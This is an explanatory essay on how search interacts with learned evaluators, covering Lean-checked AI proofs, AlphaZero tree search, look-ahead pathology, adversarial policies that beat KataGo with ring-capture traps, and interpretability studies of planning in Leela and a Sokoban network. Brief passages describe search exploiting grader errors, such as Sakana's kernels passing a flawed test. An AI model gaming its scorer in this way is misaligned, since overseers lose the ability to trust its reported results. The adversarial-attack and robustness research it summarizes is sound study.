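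The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in November. It concerns polynomials of degree *d* whose inputs are bits and whose values lie between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in the value when that bit flips. The conjecture is that if the polynomial's values vary by a fixed amount, some bit must have influence of at least one over a fixed power of *d*, however many bits there are. It implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer.

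PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes a research system that ran many instances of a non-public Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean accepted it. PSI then set the system to work on related problems, and it improved the result twice while doing so. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, writes that he doesn't know how much the surrounding system contributed compared with the model. He says he believes the proof because it has a Lean certificate and because human experts have gone through it and understood it.

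A search can be much larger than this. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI directed 10,000 AI agents at the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The agents showed that solutions can "blow up", and Lean confirmed the proof. If a fallible judge had picked the most convincing argument from so many agents, that argument might well have been wrong.

A search that ends with an exact checker still depends on fallible choices along the way. Lean can reject a faulty step, but it doesn't show which of several half-finished ideas is worth another day of computing. That choice is left to a less reliable learned verifier or the model's own judgment, either of which can abandon a good idea, as the search did in the car problem. The search may then miss a proof, but it won't accept a false one. Failures are common. When OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in early October,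 Fortnow noted in *Open No More* (2026) that its AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given.

### Where human values fit

Heavy search went wrong when it could find errors in the scorer, but did little harm when there were almost none to find. For an AI that searches for plans people would approve of, much therefore depends on whether developers can build a scorer with so few errors.

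A proof checker for human values would need a statement of what people want that is as precise as a theorem in Lean, and nobody has such a statement. Developers instead train reward models on people's choices, or they write rules and tests. The reward models have the weaknesses of learned verifiers, and the rules and tests cover only the cases their writers thought of. NIST, the US standards agency, says that the automatic grading functions used to evaluate AI must capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming. Sakana's test did neither, even though it only had to check whether a short program gave the right numbers.

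Errors about values are also harder to discover afterwards. An outsider could run Sakana's kernels and see that they failed. If an AI's plan for a school system scores well with a reward model, people may need years to find out whether it was good for the children, and even then they may disagree.

Some safety requirements are narrow enough to state exactly, for example that a program never writes outside its assigned memory. A developer could search as hard as they liked for a program with a proof of that property. The proof would cover only those writes, so the program might still do something its users hate.

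## Chess and Go engines: what tree search adds and when it misleads

The rules of Go and chess determine who won a finished game, just as Lean determines whether a proof is valid. But a program choosing a move mid-game doesn't have the final result, and there are too many possible continuations to check them all. Modern engines therefore combine a learned estimate of who is winning with a search that plays out moves under the real rules. Everyone agrees that the true goal is to win, so researchers can measure directly whether more search helps.

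### How an engine chooses a move

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go from its rules alone. Its neural network takes a board position *s* and outputs a policy, which gives a probability to every move, and a value, which estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). A program that simply plays the most probable move is an amortized policy.

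AlphaGo Zero adds Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of future positions one at a time:

1. Starting from the current position, the search moves down the tree, and at each position it takes the move with the highest selection score.
2. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it runs the network once to get that position's move probabilities and value.
3. It adds this value to the running average of every move on the path and raises their visit counts by one.
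4. When the budget runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

The selection score for move *a* in position *s* is

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

*Q* is the average value the search has found below that move, *P* is the policy's probability for it, and *N* is its visit count. The sum runs over all moves *b* from the same position, and *c* sets how much the search explores. The search mostly follows the policy at first, then relies more on the averages as visits accumulate. On the opponent's turns, it reverses the sign of the values so that it looks for the opponent's best replies.

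Suppose there are two moves. The policy gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, and after one visit each their values are +0.4 and +0.1. With *c* = 1, the next four visits might go like this:

| Visits so far | Score of A | Score of B | Next visit | Value found there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.31 | A | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.36 | B | +0.2 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.35 | A | −0.7 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.37 | B | +0.15 |

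On the first extra visit to A, the search finds a strong reply by the opponent, and A's average falls from +0.4 to −0.1. Because the policy favors A, the search visits it once more, and its average falls to −0.3, while B's is now +0.15. If these averages hold, A will have 14 of the first 100 visits and B will have 86, so the program will play B, although both the policy and the first value estimates favored A.

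### Training the search back into the network

AlphaGo Zero learns by playing against itself, with a search of 1,600 visits before each move. For every position, it stores the search's visit shares *π* and the game's eventual result *z*, which is +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a$$

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The squared term pulls the value *v* toward the real result. The sum pulls the policy *p* toward the search's choices. In the example, the policy starts at 0.7 and 0.3 while the search's shares are 0.14 and 0.86, so the sum contributes 1.09 to the loss. It falls to its minimum of 0.40 when the policy matches the search.

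After enough of this training, the network favors B before any search. The next search starts from this better policy and can use its visits to examine deeper lines of play, and its results become new training targets. DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero as "its own teacher". Developers have since tried similar loops with language models.

The policy learns to imitate a search that relies on the network's own value estimates. If the search fails to correct an error, training can copy that error into the policy. Actual game results limit this because they also correct the value network, but only for the kinds of position that self-play reaches.

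Over about 40 days, the larger version of AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself. Silver and colleagues then measured how much of its strength came from search by rating it with and without search on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The network alone scored 3,055, and with five seconds of search per move it scored 5,185. If the scale holds over a gap that wide, the network alone would win about one game in 210,000 against the version with search.

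Even without search, the network was strong. Its Elo rating was close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program that used search on 176 graphics processors and had beaten the European champion. Through training, the network had learned to do in a single run much of what had previously required search. Researchers have also examined a chess network of this kind for signs that it looks ahead internally.

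Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) successfully applied the same method to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, calling the program AlphaZero. In a 100-game chess match, AlphaZero lost no games to Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, although it examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero also gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did.

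### Which value errors a search corrects

In the small example, the network overrated the position after move A, and the search corrected this value error by looking at the opponent's reply. The rules of the game make this possible because they let the search generate only positions that can really occur and, if it reaches the end of a game, replace the network's estimate with the true result. Positions closer to the end also tend to be easier to judge.

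But choosing the best-looking continuation also favors overrated ones. Suppose a player has 20 moves, all of them losing, and the value network has an independent 10% chance of scoring each resulting position as a win. A search that looks one move ahead and picks the highest estimate will find at least one apparent win 88% of the time. This would usually mislead a search run a move earlier to decide whether to enter the position. Once the player is in the position, the error does no harm, because every move loses anyway.

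Monte Carlo tree search is less exposed to this because it averages many estimates, so one inflated value has little influence if later visits to nearby positions produce lower ones. The average is still weighted toward high estimates, because promising moves get more visits, and averaging can't remove an error that all the nearby positions share. More search therefore helps if it reaches real endings or positions that the network evaluates correctly, but it can do harm if it only adds estimates with the same error.

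### Look-ahead pathology

In the early 1980s, Donald Beal, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl found artificial games in which searching deeper with minimax led to worse decisions, an effect called look-ahead pathology. Minimax scores the positions at a fixed depth and works backward, taking the highest score on the player's own turns and the lowest on the opponent's.

One such game is Pearl's board splitting. It starts with a square board filled at random with ones and zeros. One player cuts the board vertically into strips and keeps one, then the other cuts the remaining piece horizontally and keeps one part. They alternate until a single square is left. The horizontal player wins if that square is a one, and otherwise the vertical player wins. The number of ones on a board predicts the winner fairly accurately, and more accurately as the board shrinks. But Nau found that on large enough boards, a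 program using this count could choose worse moves when it looked further ahead.

Nau blamed the lack of connection between neighboring positions. In chess, a player with a large advantage usually keeps it after most sensible moves, so the estimate for one position is evidence about nearby ones. In board splitting, one piece of the board reveals little about the next. Pearl instead blamed the lack of early endings. Every game of board splitting lasts the same number of moves, so a search that stops before the last move never reaches a true result. Chess has many early endings, and a deeper search finds more of them.

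Abramson (1985), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, tested Pearl's explanation by changing only the scoring. The new scorer still counted ones, but it also detected some boards that a player was certain to win, such as one with a complete row of ones. Each test used the same 100 random boards at every search depth. The new scorer eliminated the pathology wherever the plain count had shown it. It also helped on a smaller board where the plain count showed no pathology: a player who searched ten levels into a twelve-level game won 66 of 100 games with the plain count and 90 with the new scorer. The tests covered only a few board sizes, but they support the view that a few exact values can keep a search from magnifying the errors in its estimates.

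Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, summarize later work by Nau and colleagues, who in 2010 combined the competing explanations. They found that pathology was worst under three conditions:

- Players have many moves to choose from.
- Neighboring positions have weakly related true values.
- The scorer is coarse, with only a few distinct values.

They found that it wasn't widespread in real games, though it could appear in parts of chess and in variants of Kalah, a board game played with seeds.

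Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether Monte Carlo tree search has the same weakness. They generated games in which every position is a win for one side. When the player to move is winning, one move always keeps the win, and each other move loses it with probability *γ*, the "critical rate", so at *γ* = 1 only one move wins. To see whether real games are similar, they used Stockfish to estimate the critical rate in sampled chess positions. It was above 0.9 in about 40% to 50% of them.

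They then ran searches of 10 to 100,000 visits on 500 games per setting. At *γ* = 1, extra search made decisions worse regardless of the other settings. At 0.9, the harm appeared mainly when there were many moves and the search explored them evenly, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared.

They also proved that more search can hurt even with a perfect scorer. For the harshest game, with two moves per turn, the table shows the share of positions at different depths below each move that are truly won for the player who is choosing.

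| Depth | Below the winning move | Below the losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 6 | 68.75% | 65.6% |

Both shares approach two-thirds, so a search that spreads its visits evenly and averages the results gets less and less information about which move wins, even though every value it averages is correct. Minimax with a perfect scorer would avoid this problem.

The proof requires the search to spread its visits very evenly across moves. For a search of 1,000 visits, the exploration constant has to be about 8,500, although pathology appeared in the experiments at much smaller values. The experiments also used an older form of Monte Carlo tree search, which has no policy network to direct it toward good moves. Chess and Go engines get stronger on average with more search, so these results are a warning about particular kinds of positions and games.

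### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

An engine that is strong on average can still make rare, severe errors. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) looked for such errors in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. During its search, the adversary could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no other special advantages. Training the stronger of two versions of the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

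The weaker version of the adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by getting KataGo to pass when the scoring rules gave the adversary the win. A small amount of search largely removed this weakness, because the game ends when both players pass, so a search has to look only two moves ahead to find the true score. At 8 visits per move, the adversary could still win 88% of games if it modeled KataGo's search exactly, but at 16 visits it won only 8%.

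Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing too early and trained the stronger adversary, which found a more lasting weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often changes its estimate only one move before the capture. A novice could see the danger, and amateurs beat the adversary easily. The table shows the adversary's results against KataGo at different amounts of search, with early passing allowed.

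| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already far stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, while 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The two largest budgets were tested over 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance, but the drop from 97.3% is too large to be chance.

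The win rates alone don't show that KataGo judged the rings better, because the adversary predicted KataGo's moves as if it used no search, and those predictions got worse as KataGo searched more. To avoid this problem, a Go expert on the team took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each where it could still have won. KataGo chose a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits and in eight with 500,000.

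Those games came from an earlier stage of the adversary's training. Further training against KataGo with more search made its traps deeper. In games it won against KataGo with 10 million visits, the decisive mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. Looking even two moves further ahead takes much more computation, because a search that considers three moves per turn would have to examine nine times as many positions.

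The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move, and gave it a billion visits on each. It chose a losing move in all five. Wang and colleagues conclude that search helps make the program more robust, but that without "revolutionary progress in hardware", search alone is unlikely to remove this vulnerability.

The adversary's training found the errors in KataGo's value network, whereas in Alex Turner's thought experiment an agent's own search finds the errors in its scorer. KataGo's search worked against the attack, but slowly, because the network's estimates were wrong for almost every position leading to the capture. Averaging more of them didn't help until the search came close to the capture.

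### What later defenses achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with these rings. This worked against the original adversary, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000.

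Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defense and two others. In one of the others, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against the result, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the adversaries it had trained against. The table gives the win rates of the adversaries trained specifically against each defended program.

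| Defended program | KataGo at 4,096 visits | KataGo at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| After the nine-round arms race | 59% | 42% |

The defenses lowered the attackers' win rate below the original 97% at 4,096 visits, and attackers needed more computation to succeed. Defending against a known attack took little computation, but new attacks still beat every program. Most of these new attacks still used rings, with changes that a person would hardly notice. The repeated rounds of attack and defense also weakened ordinary play. The original KataGo network, which had no defense, won 66% of its games against the final defended version.

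The defenses worked better when the program also searched more. Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary against the final version, using less than 5% of the computation spent on the defense. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Another attack, which led KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, also worked less well at high search budgets. Against the strongest ring attacks, extra search helped much less than it does in ordinary play, where a program that searches more soon beats a copy of itself that searches less.

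In the remaining defense, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a transformer. Playing at 65,536 visits, the transformer version lost 78% of games to an adversary trained against it, so the convolutional design was not the cause. They suspect the cause is self-play, because a program that only plays itself may rarely create these rings, and then its network can't learn to judge them from either the search results or the final scores. Training against a much larger variety of attacks might fix this, but in the arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

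## Inside a chess network: look-ahead without a search program

A chess engine's network still plays well with the tree search switched off. Training may therefore have built something like a search inside the network, where nobody can look up its scoring rule.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how strong a chess program can get without tree search. They took 10 million online games and had the Stockfish 16 engine estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in every position. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. To choose a move, their program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest prediction, without playing out any replies.

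On the chess website Lichess, the program reached a rating of 2895 in blitz (fast games) against people, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Against other programs it reached only 2299. People often resign lost positions where a program would play on, and other programs may punish this one's occasional tactical mistakes more than people do. When several moves looked certain to win, the program tended to drift between winning plans, so Stockfish chose among them. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer the label "master" for such networks, because nobody has tested them in slow games.

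Memorization can't explain this strength. The program solved 95.4% of 10,000 test puzzles, and only 1.3% of those started from a position in its training data. Tree search still adds a lot. In the same tournament, the network of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, was rated 2,292 on its own and 2,858 with a search of 400 visits per move. At that gap, the weaker player can expect about 4% of the points.

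### Leela's network and the puzzles

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied only the policy network of Leela, an open-source chess engine built on AlphaZero's method. They ran the network once per position, without the tree search.

Leela's network is a transformer with 15 layers that processes the 64 squares of the board, much as a language model's transformer processes a row of tokens. Each square has its own list of 768 numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which carry information between squares. A move's probability depends on the final activations of just two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands, called the target square. Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela might also store information about later moves on the squares those moves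 involve.

The researchers counted moves by both sides, so the third move is the player's second. In one puzzle, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

Many chess positions need no look-ahead, so the researchers selected ones that probably do. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and removed any in which a much smaller network gave more than 10% probability to one of the player's correct moves. Of the rest, they kept those that Leela solved and in which the opponent's reply was fairly predictable. About 22,500 puzzles remained, most involving a sacrifice.

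### Three kinds of evidence for look-ahead

Activation patching tests whether a network needs the information stored in a particular place. Jenner and colleagues run Leela on a puzzle, then on a "corrupted" copy with one small change, such as an extra pawn, that spoils the winning move. They then repeat the original run, but at one layer they replace one square's activations with those from the corrupted copy. If the winning move becomes much less likely, the replaced activations held information Leela needed. The researchers choose changes that strongly affect Leela's choice of move but barely affect the smaller network's, to isolate whatever Leela does better.

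They measured the effect by the fall in the winning move's log odds,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where *p* is the probability Leela gives it. In early layers, the changed square mattered most, since nothing else differed between the two boards. In late layers, it was the first move's target square, which directly affects the output. But in the middle layers, the third move's target square stood out. Overwriting it at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Even the most important of the remaining squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, which would take 50% down to 37%. In the example, Leela's decision about g6 depends heavily on what it has computed about h4.

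The attention heads provided more evidence. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Its attention pattern is a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, which set how much information each square receives from every other square. Setting the single number for this link to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 to zero had a much smaller effect.

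Other heads follow the movements of one type of piece, such as the 22 that link squares a knight's move apart. Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of that move's target square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. Leela therefore seems to compute what a piece could do from a square it has not yet reached.

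Finally, they trained a probe, a small classifier that tries to read a fact from a network's activations. Given the first move's target square *t₁*, it scores every square *y* by

$$h_y^{\top}M\,h_{t_1}$$

where *h* is a square's list of activations and *M* is a matrix that the probe learns from 70% of the puzzles. The square with the highest score is its guess for where the third move will land. On the other puzzles, the guess was right 92% of the time after layer 12. Probes trained on a copy of Leela with random parameters managed only 15%, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself.

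A probe can find information that a network never uses, which is why the patching results matter. In Filan's podcast interview *38.3 - Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner said the probe alone would not have justified claims about how Leela works. The team had no experiment in which editing Leela's representation of future moves made it switch to an alternative they had chosen, and in some puzzles their interventions had no effect.

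### How far ahead Leela looks

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) used the same methods on longer puzzles and found that the effect depends strongly on the kind of position. In some puzzles, the player sacrificed two pieces in a row, the opponent captured each where it landed, and the fifth move of the sequence went to a new square. Patching that square had a strong effect. When the fifth move instead captured a piece that the opponent had just moved, patching its target square had almost no effect.

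By the seventh move, the effect was small and a probe did only slightly better than on a random network, so seven moves is probably near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. The head in layer 12 also carries information back from the fifth move, and to a small extent from the seventh. It responds to similar patterns of captures early and late in a line, which suggests a fairly general mechanism. But it matters most in lines that end in checkmate, and a different head matters more in other lines.

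### Look-ahead or long patterns?

These results don't prove that Leela works through a sequence of moves. A commenter on Jenner's blog post about the research, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, suggested that Leela recognizes patterns several moves long. It might have learned that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. Such a pattern would also involve h4, so patching that square could have an effect whether Leela looks ahead or recognizes the pattern. A general look-ahead procedure should work in unfamiliar positions, whereas a network has to learn a pattern and its exceptions from many examples.

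In September 2024, the critic published a test using composed chess problems, which look unlike positions from ordinary games. In 1,895 of them, White had only one winning move, and Leela's top choice was that move slightly more than half the time. The critic reasoned that if Leela had seen the mate, it should find short mates more easily than long ones, and its separate estimate of the game's result should be confident when it finds the right move.

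Neither prediction held. Leela found the first move more often in longer mates, perhaps because composers of short problems choose more surprising first moves. Its estimated chance of winning was about 40% for the mates it solved and 30% for those it didn't, regardless of length. When White was far behind in material, the estimate was almost zero even in puzzles that Leela solved. The critic concluded that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of Leela's strength, though look-ahead might occasionally help.

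Jenner replied that these problems were probably so hard that Leela often got the first move right by luck, because the move looked natural. The original study had tried to exclude such cases by removing puzzles that the small network could solve. Jenner thought it plausible that look-ahead contributes only a small part of Leela's strength and that most of its parameters store patterns, but did not accept that the test had ruled out a larger role for look-ahead.

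The two sets of results are compatible. Jenner and colleagues chose positions where look-ahead was most likely and found good evidence of it, while the critic's test suggests that the look-ahead doesn't carry over well to strange positions. Cruz also could not determine whether the behavior was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

### Look-ahead, comparison and open-ended search

Arguments about chess networks often merge three claims:

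- **Look-ahead:** the network represents later moves and uses them to choose the present one.
- **Comparison:** it weighs several lines of play against each other.
- **Open-ended search:** it can search deeper when a position is harder or when it has more computing time.

Jenner and colleagues claimed only that the network looks ahead. A network could do this without comparing two lines, by following one promising line and playing a safe move if that line turned out badly.

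There is some evidence that Leela compares alternative lines of play. Cruz found 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves at least 30% probability each and gave high-confidence predictions of how both lines would continue. Patching the third move's target square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other. The samples were small, with 36 to 111 puzzles for each pattern of squares. Jenner described a similar informal test on a few positions with two routes to checkmate. Disrupting one route left Leela's estimate of its chances high, but disrupting both lowered it sharply.

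In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a newer Leela network. They broke its layers down into features, simpler components that respond to things like an enemy knight or a square a bishop can reach. For each position, they listed the 100 features that most affected each of the top two moves. Only 7% of the features on either list appeared on both. Leela seems to evaluate candidate moves largely in parallel, though the small overlap doesn't show how many moves ahead each evaluation looks.

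There is no comparable evidence that the network does open-ended search. Leela's tree search can use a million visits on a hard position, but its network always has the same 15 layers. Adding layers does not always help. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers in a small network while keeping the number of parameters fixed. It solved 79.5% of puzzles with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32.

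Miłosz and colleagues tested the newer Leela network on forced mates of different lengths, counting only the winner's moves. The network had to get every one of those moves right.

| Mate in | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

Longer puzzles offer more chances for a mistake, but their first moves also seem harder to find. If a correct first move leads to a position about as hard as a typical mate one move shorter, dividing each figure by the one above it estimates how often the network gets the first move right. This gives 99% for mate in two, 94% for three, 83% for four and 75% for five. A tree search with enough time could solve all of these puzzles.

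### When Leela finds the move but plays another

Even when look-ahead works, it may not decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's output stage to the activations at earlier layers, which shows what the network would play if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer preferred the winning move but the final output did not. Signs of look-ahead were still present in these puzzles, as a probe could identify the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved.

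Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's late layers shift toward safer play. When they adjusted the activations in a late layer to put less weight on the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The kind of search that Leela learns to imitate put 93% of its visits on the winning move, so the training objective did not cause the failures. More likely, Leela had learned to play cautiously, which works in ordinary games, and wrongly did the same in these puzzles.

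A little explicit search would have helped. In 97% of these puzzles, Leela's value estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move it chose. Lin and colleagues describe an even simpler failure, in which the newer network gave a mate in one a probability of 28.8% and another move 35.8%. A program that tried each legal move would have found the checkmate.

None of this shows that Leela is a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, which requires an internal objective as well as a search. Jenner doubts that Leela contains a compact representation of its goal that someone could replace with a different one. Any search inside it probably relies on many rules of thumb specific to chess.

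Training can still push a network like this too far toward a proxy. Ruoss and colleagues found that puzzle accuracy correlated well with playing strength. But when Miłosz and colleagues trained the newer Leela network further on puzzles alone, its accuracy on 100,000 test puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8% while its playing strength fell by 258 Elo points. The puzzle-trained network lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original.

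## A Sokoban network that learned to plan

Leela's chess network has a fixed number of layers, so it can't work longer on a harder position. A much smaller network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban can spend more computation on harder positions, because it runs the same layers repeatedly and carries its intermediate results from one move to the next. Researchers have worked out much of the procedure it uses to choose a route.

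In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push one box at a time but can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there for good. A box can also block the only corridor to another box's target. One bad push can make a level impossible to finish, so it helps to work out the later pushes before making the first.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on levels with four boxes. Its core has three layers, and each layer stores 32 numbers, called channels, for every square of the board. The network runs all three layers three times before each move. If *s* is the stored state, *i* is the encoded picture of the board and *f* is one run through the layers, then

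$$s_t=f(f(f(s_{t-1},i_t),i_t),i_t)$$

The network therefore applies nine layers of computation per move, and it also has whatever it stored earlier.

Guez and colleagues trained the network with ordinary model-free reinforcement learning, giving it no model of what a move does, no search routine and no examples of plans. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of unseen levels from the easiest set. On the hardest set, a variant with more layers solved 80% in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a smaller network solved 94% in 10 hours.

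### Extra time to think

Guez and colleagues then gave trained networks idle steps at the start of a level, during which the network kept receiving the same board as input and its moves had no effect. This raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network and measured a gain of 4.7% from six idle steps, with a slight decline beyond 16 steps.

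Much of the gain came from avoiding hasty pushes. Without the extra steps, the network failed some levels that it solved with them, and in those levels it put its first box on a target about four steps too early. In one, it blocked a second box's path while moving the first.

The network had also learned to gain time by itself. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, usually near the start of a level, despite a penalty of 0.1 points per step. Finishing a level earned 10 points, so a six-step circle makes up for its penalty if it raises the chance of finishing by about six percentage points, ignoring smaller rewards. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six idle steps removed about 75% of the early circles. When they retrained the network with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty, it replaced many of its circling moves with standing still.

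Extra time could help the network even if it doesn't plan. A reader of *Pacing outside the box*, a blog post about the 2024 research, asked whether the network might be extracting more complex features of the current board, as a deeper network would. Answering that required looking at what changes inside the network during the extra time.

### Reading the plan

The 2024 study trained linear probes on the network's stored state. For each square, one probe predicted which way, if any, a box would next move from there. It correctly identified over 90% of box moves even 50 steps ahead. The plan decoded by the probes also became longer and more accurate during idle steps. While the network walked in circles, the plan's accuracy improved by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 at matching times when it wasn't circling.

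Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used similar probes on another network of the same design. They saw its planned routes extend forward from boxes and backward from targets, several parts at once. In some levels, the network first planned an obvious route that didn't work, then replaced it with a longer one or reassigned boxes to different targets.

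To test whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route. They changed the stored numbers *g* at selected squares by adding a vector *w* that the probe had learned for a particular direction, or for "never":

$$g'=g+w$$

The researchers added a vector for "never" along the short route and a vector for the direction leading into the long one. If the plan controls behavior, the network should then solve the level by the long route. This worked in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer, when the player had to walk the route, and in 56% to 81% when a box had to be pushed along it. Random vectors of similar size succeeded at most about a third of the time.

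Bush and colleagues also examined copies of the network saved early in training and found that the ability to solve more levels with extra time appeared along with the readable plans. This is good evidence that the network uses the extra time to improve its plans, though probes alone don't show how it builds them.

### How a route forms

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, studied the network's weights and individual channels. They classed 59 of its 96 channels as path channels, which hold future moves. A high value at a square in the "box down" channel means the network plans to push a box down from that square. Adjacent squares with matching values form a route. Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead, so the network can plan to push one box right from a square and later push another box down from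 it.

Small grids of weights, called kernels, carry values from each square to its neighbors. Some extend a route straight ahead and others add a turn. The kernels work in both directions, so a route can grow from either end.

Taufeeque and colleagues traced one box through a level of 20 × 20 squares with a dead end:

1. The network marks short pieces of route beside the box and beside its target.
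2. The kernels extend one piece forward from the box and the other backward from the target.
3. The backward piece reaches a junction where it could go straight up or turn. The straight-ahead kernels have larger weights, so the upward branch gets the higher value and suppresses the other.
4. The upward branch meets a wall, turns, and runs into a second wall. The second wall produces a negative value.
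5. The kernels carry this negative value back along the branch, which weakens it as far as the junction.
6. The branch that lost at the junction now grows instead. It joins the piece coming from the box, which completes the route.

The dead end appeared in the network's channels at step 5, and the correct route by step 9. When the researchers made the values at the second wall positive, the network kept the bad branch and drew a route through the wall.

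A level with two equally good routes showed how the network settles on the stronger path. Both routes appeared at once, with similar values at the box's square. The channels for different directions inhibit each other, and the weights slightly favored "down", so the route that started down soon eliminated the one that started right. When the researchers cut the connections between the channels for those two directions, both routes stayed active.

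### Do the channels control the moves?

To find out where the network stores its plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the older memory in selected channels, leaving only what the network could compute from the previous view of the board. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The difference in group size doesn't explain the gap, because erasing the older memory in 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

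They also edited channels during play to make the network choose a different move. The table compares the success of these edits with that of edits based on the 2024 probes.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that pick out the next move | 98.9% to 99.7% |
| Box-path channels | 86.3% |
| Player-path channels | 53.2% |
| Probe for box moves | 82.5% |
| Probe for player moves | 20.7% |

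Scores were lower for player moves partly because the test included moves that push a box as well as moves that don't, and the player's path matters only when the player isn't pushing. The probes did worse because they also used channels that only correlate with the plan.

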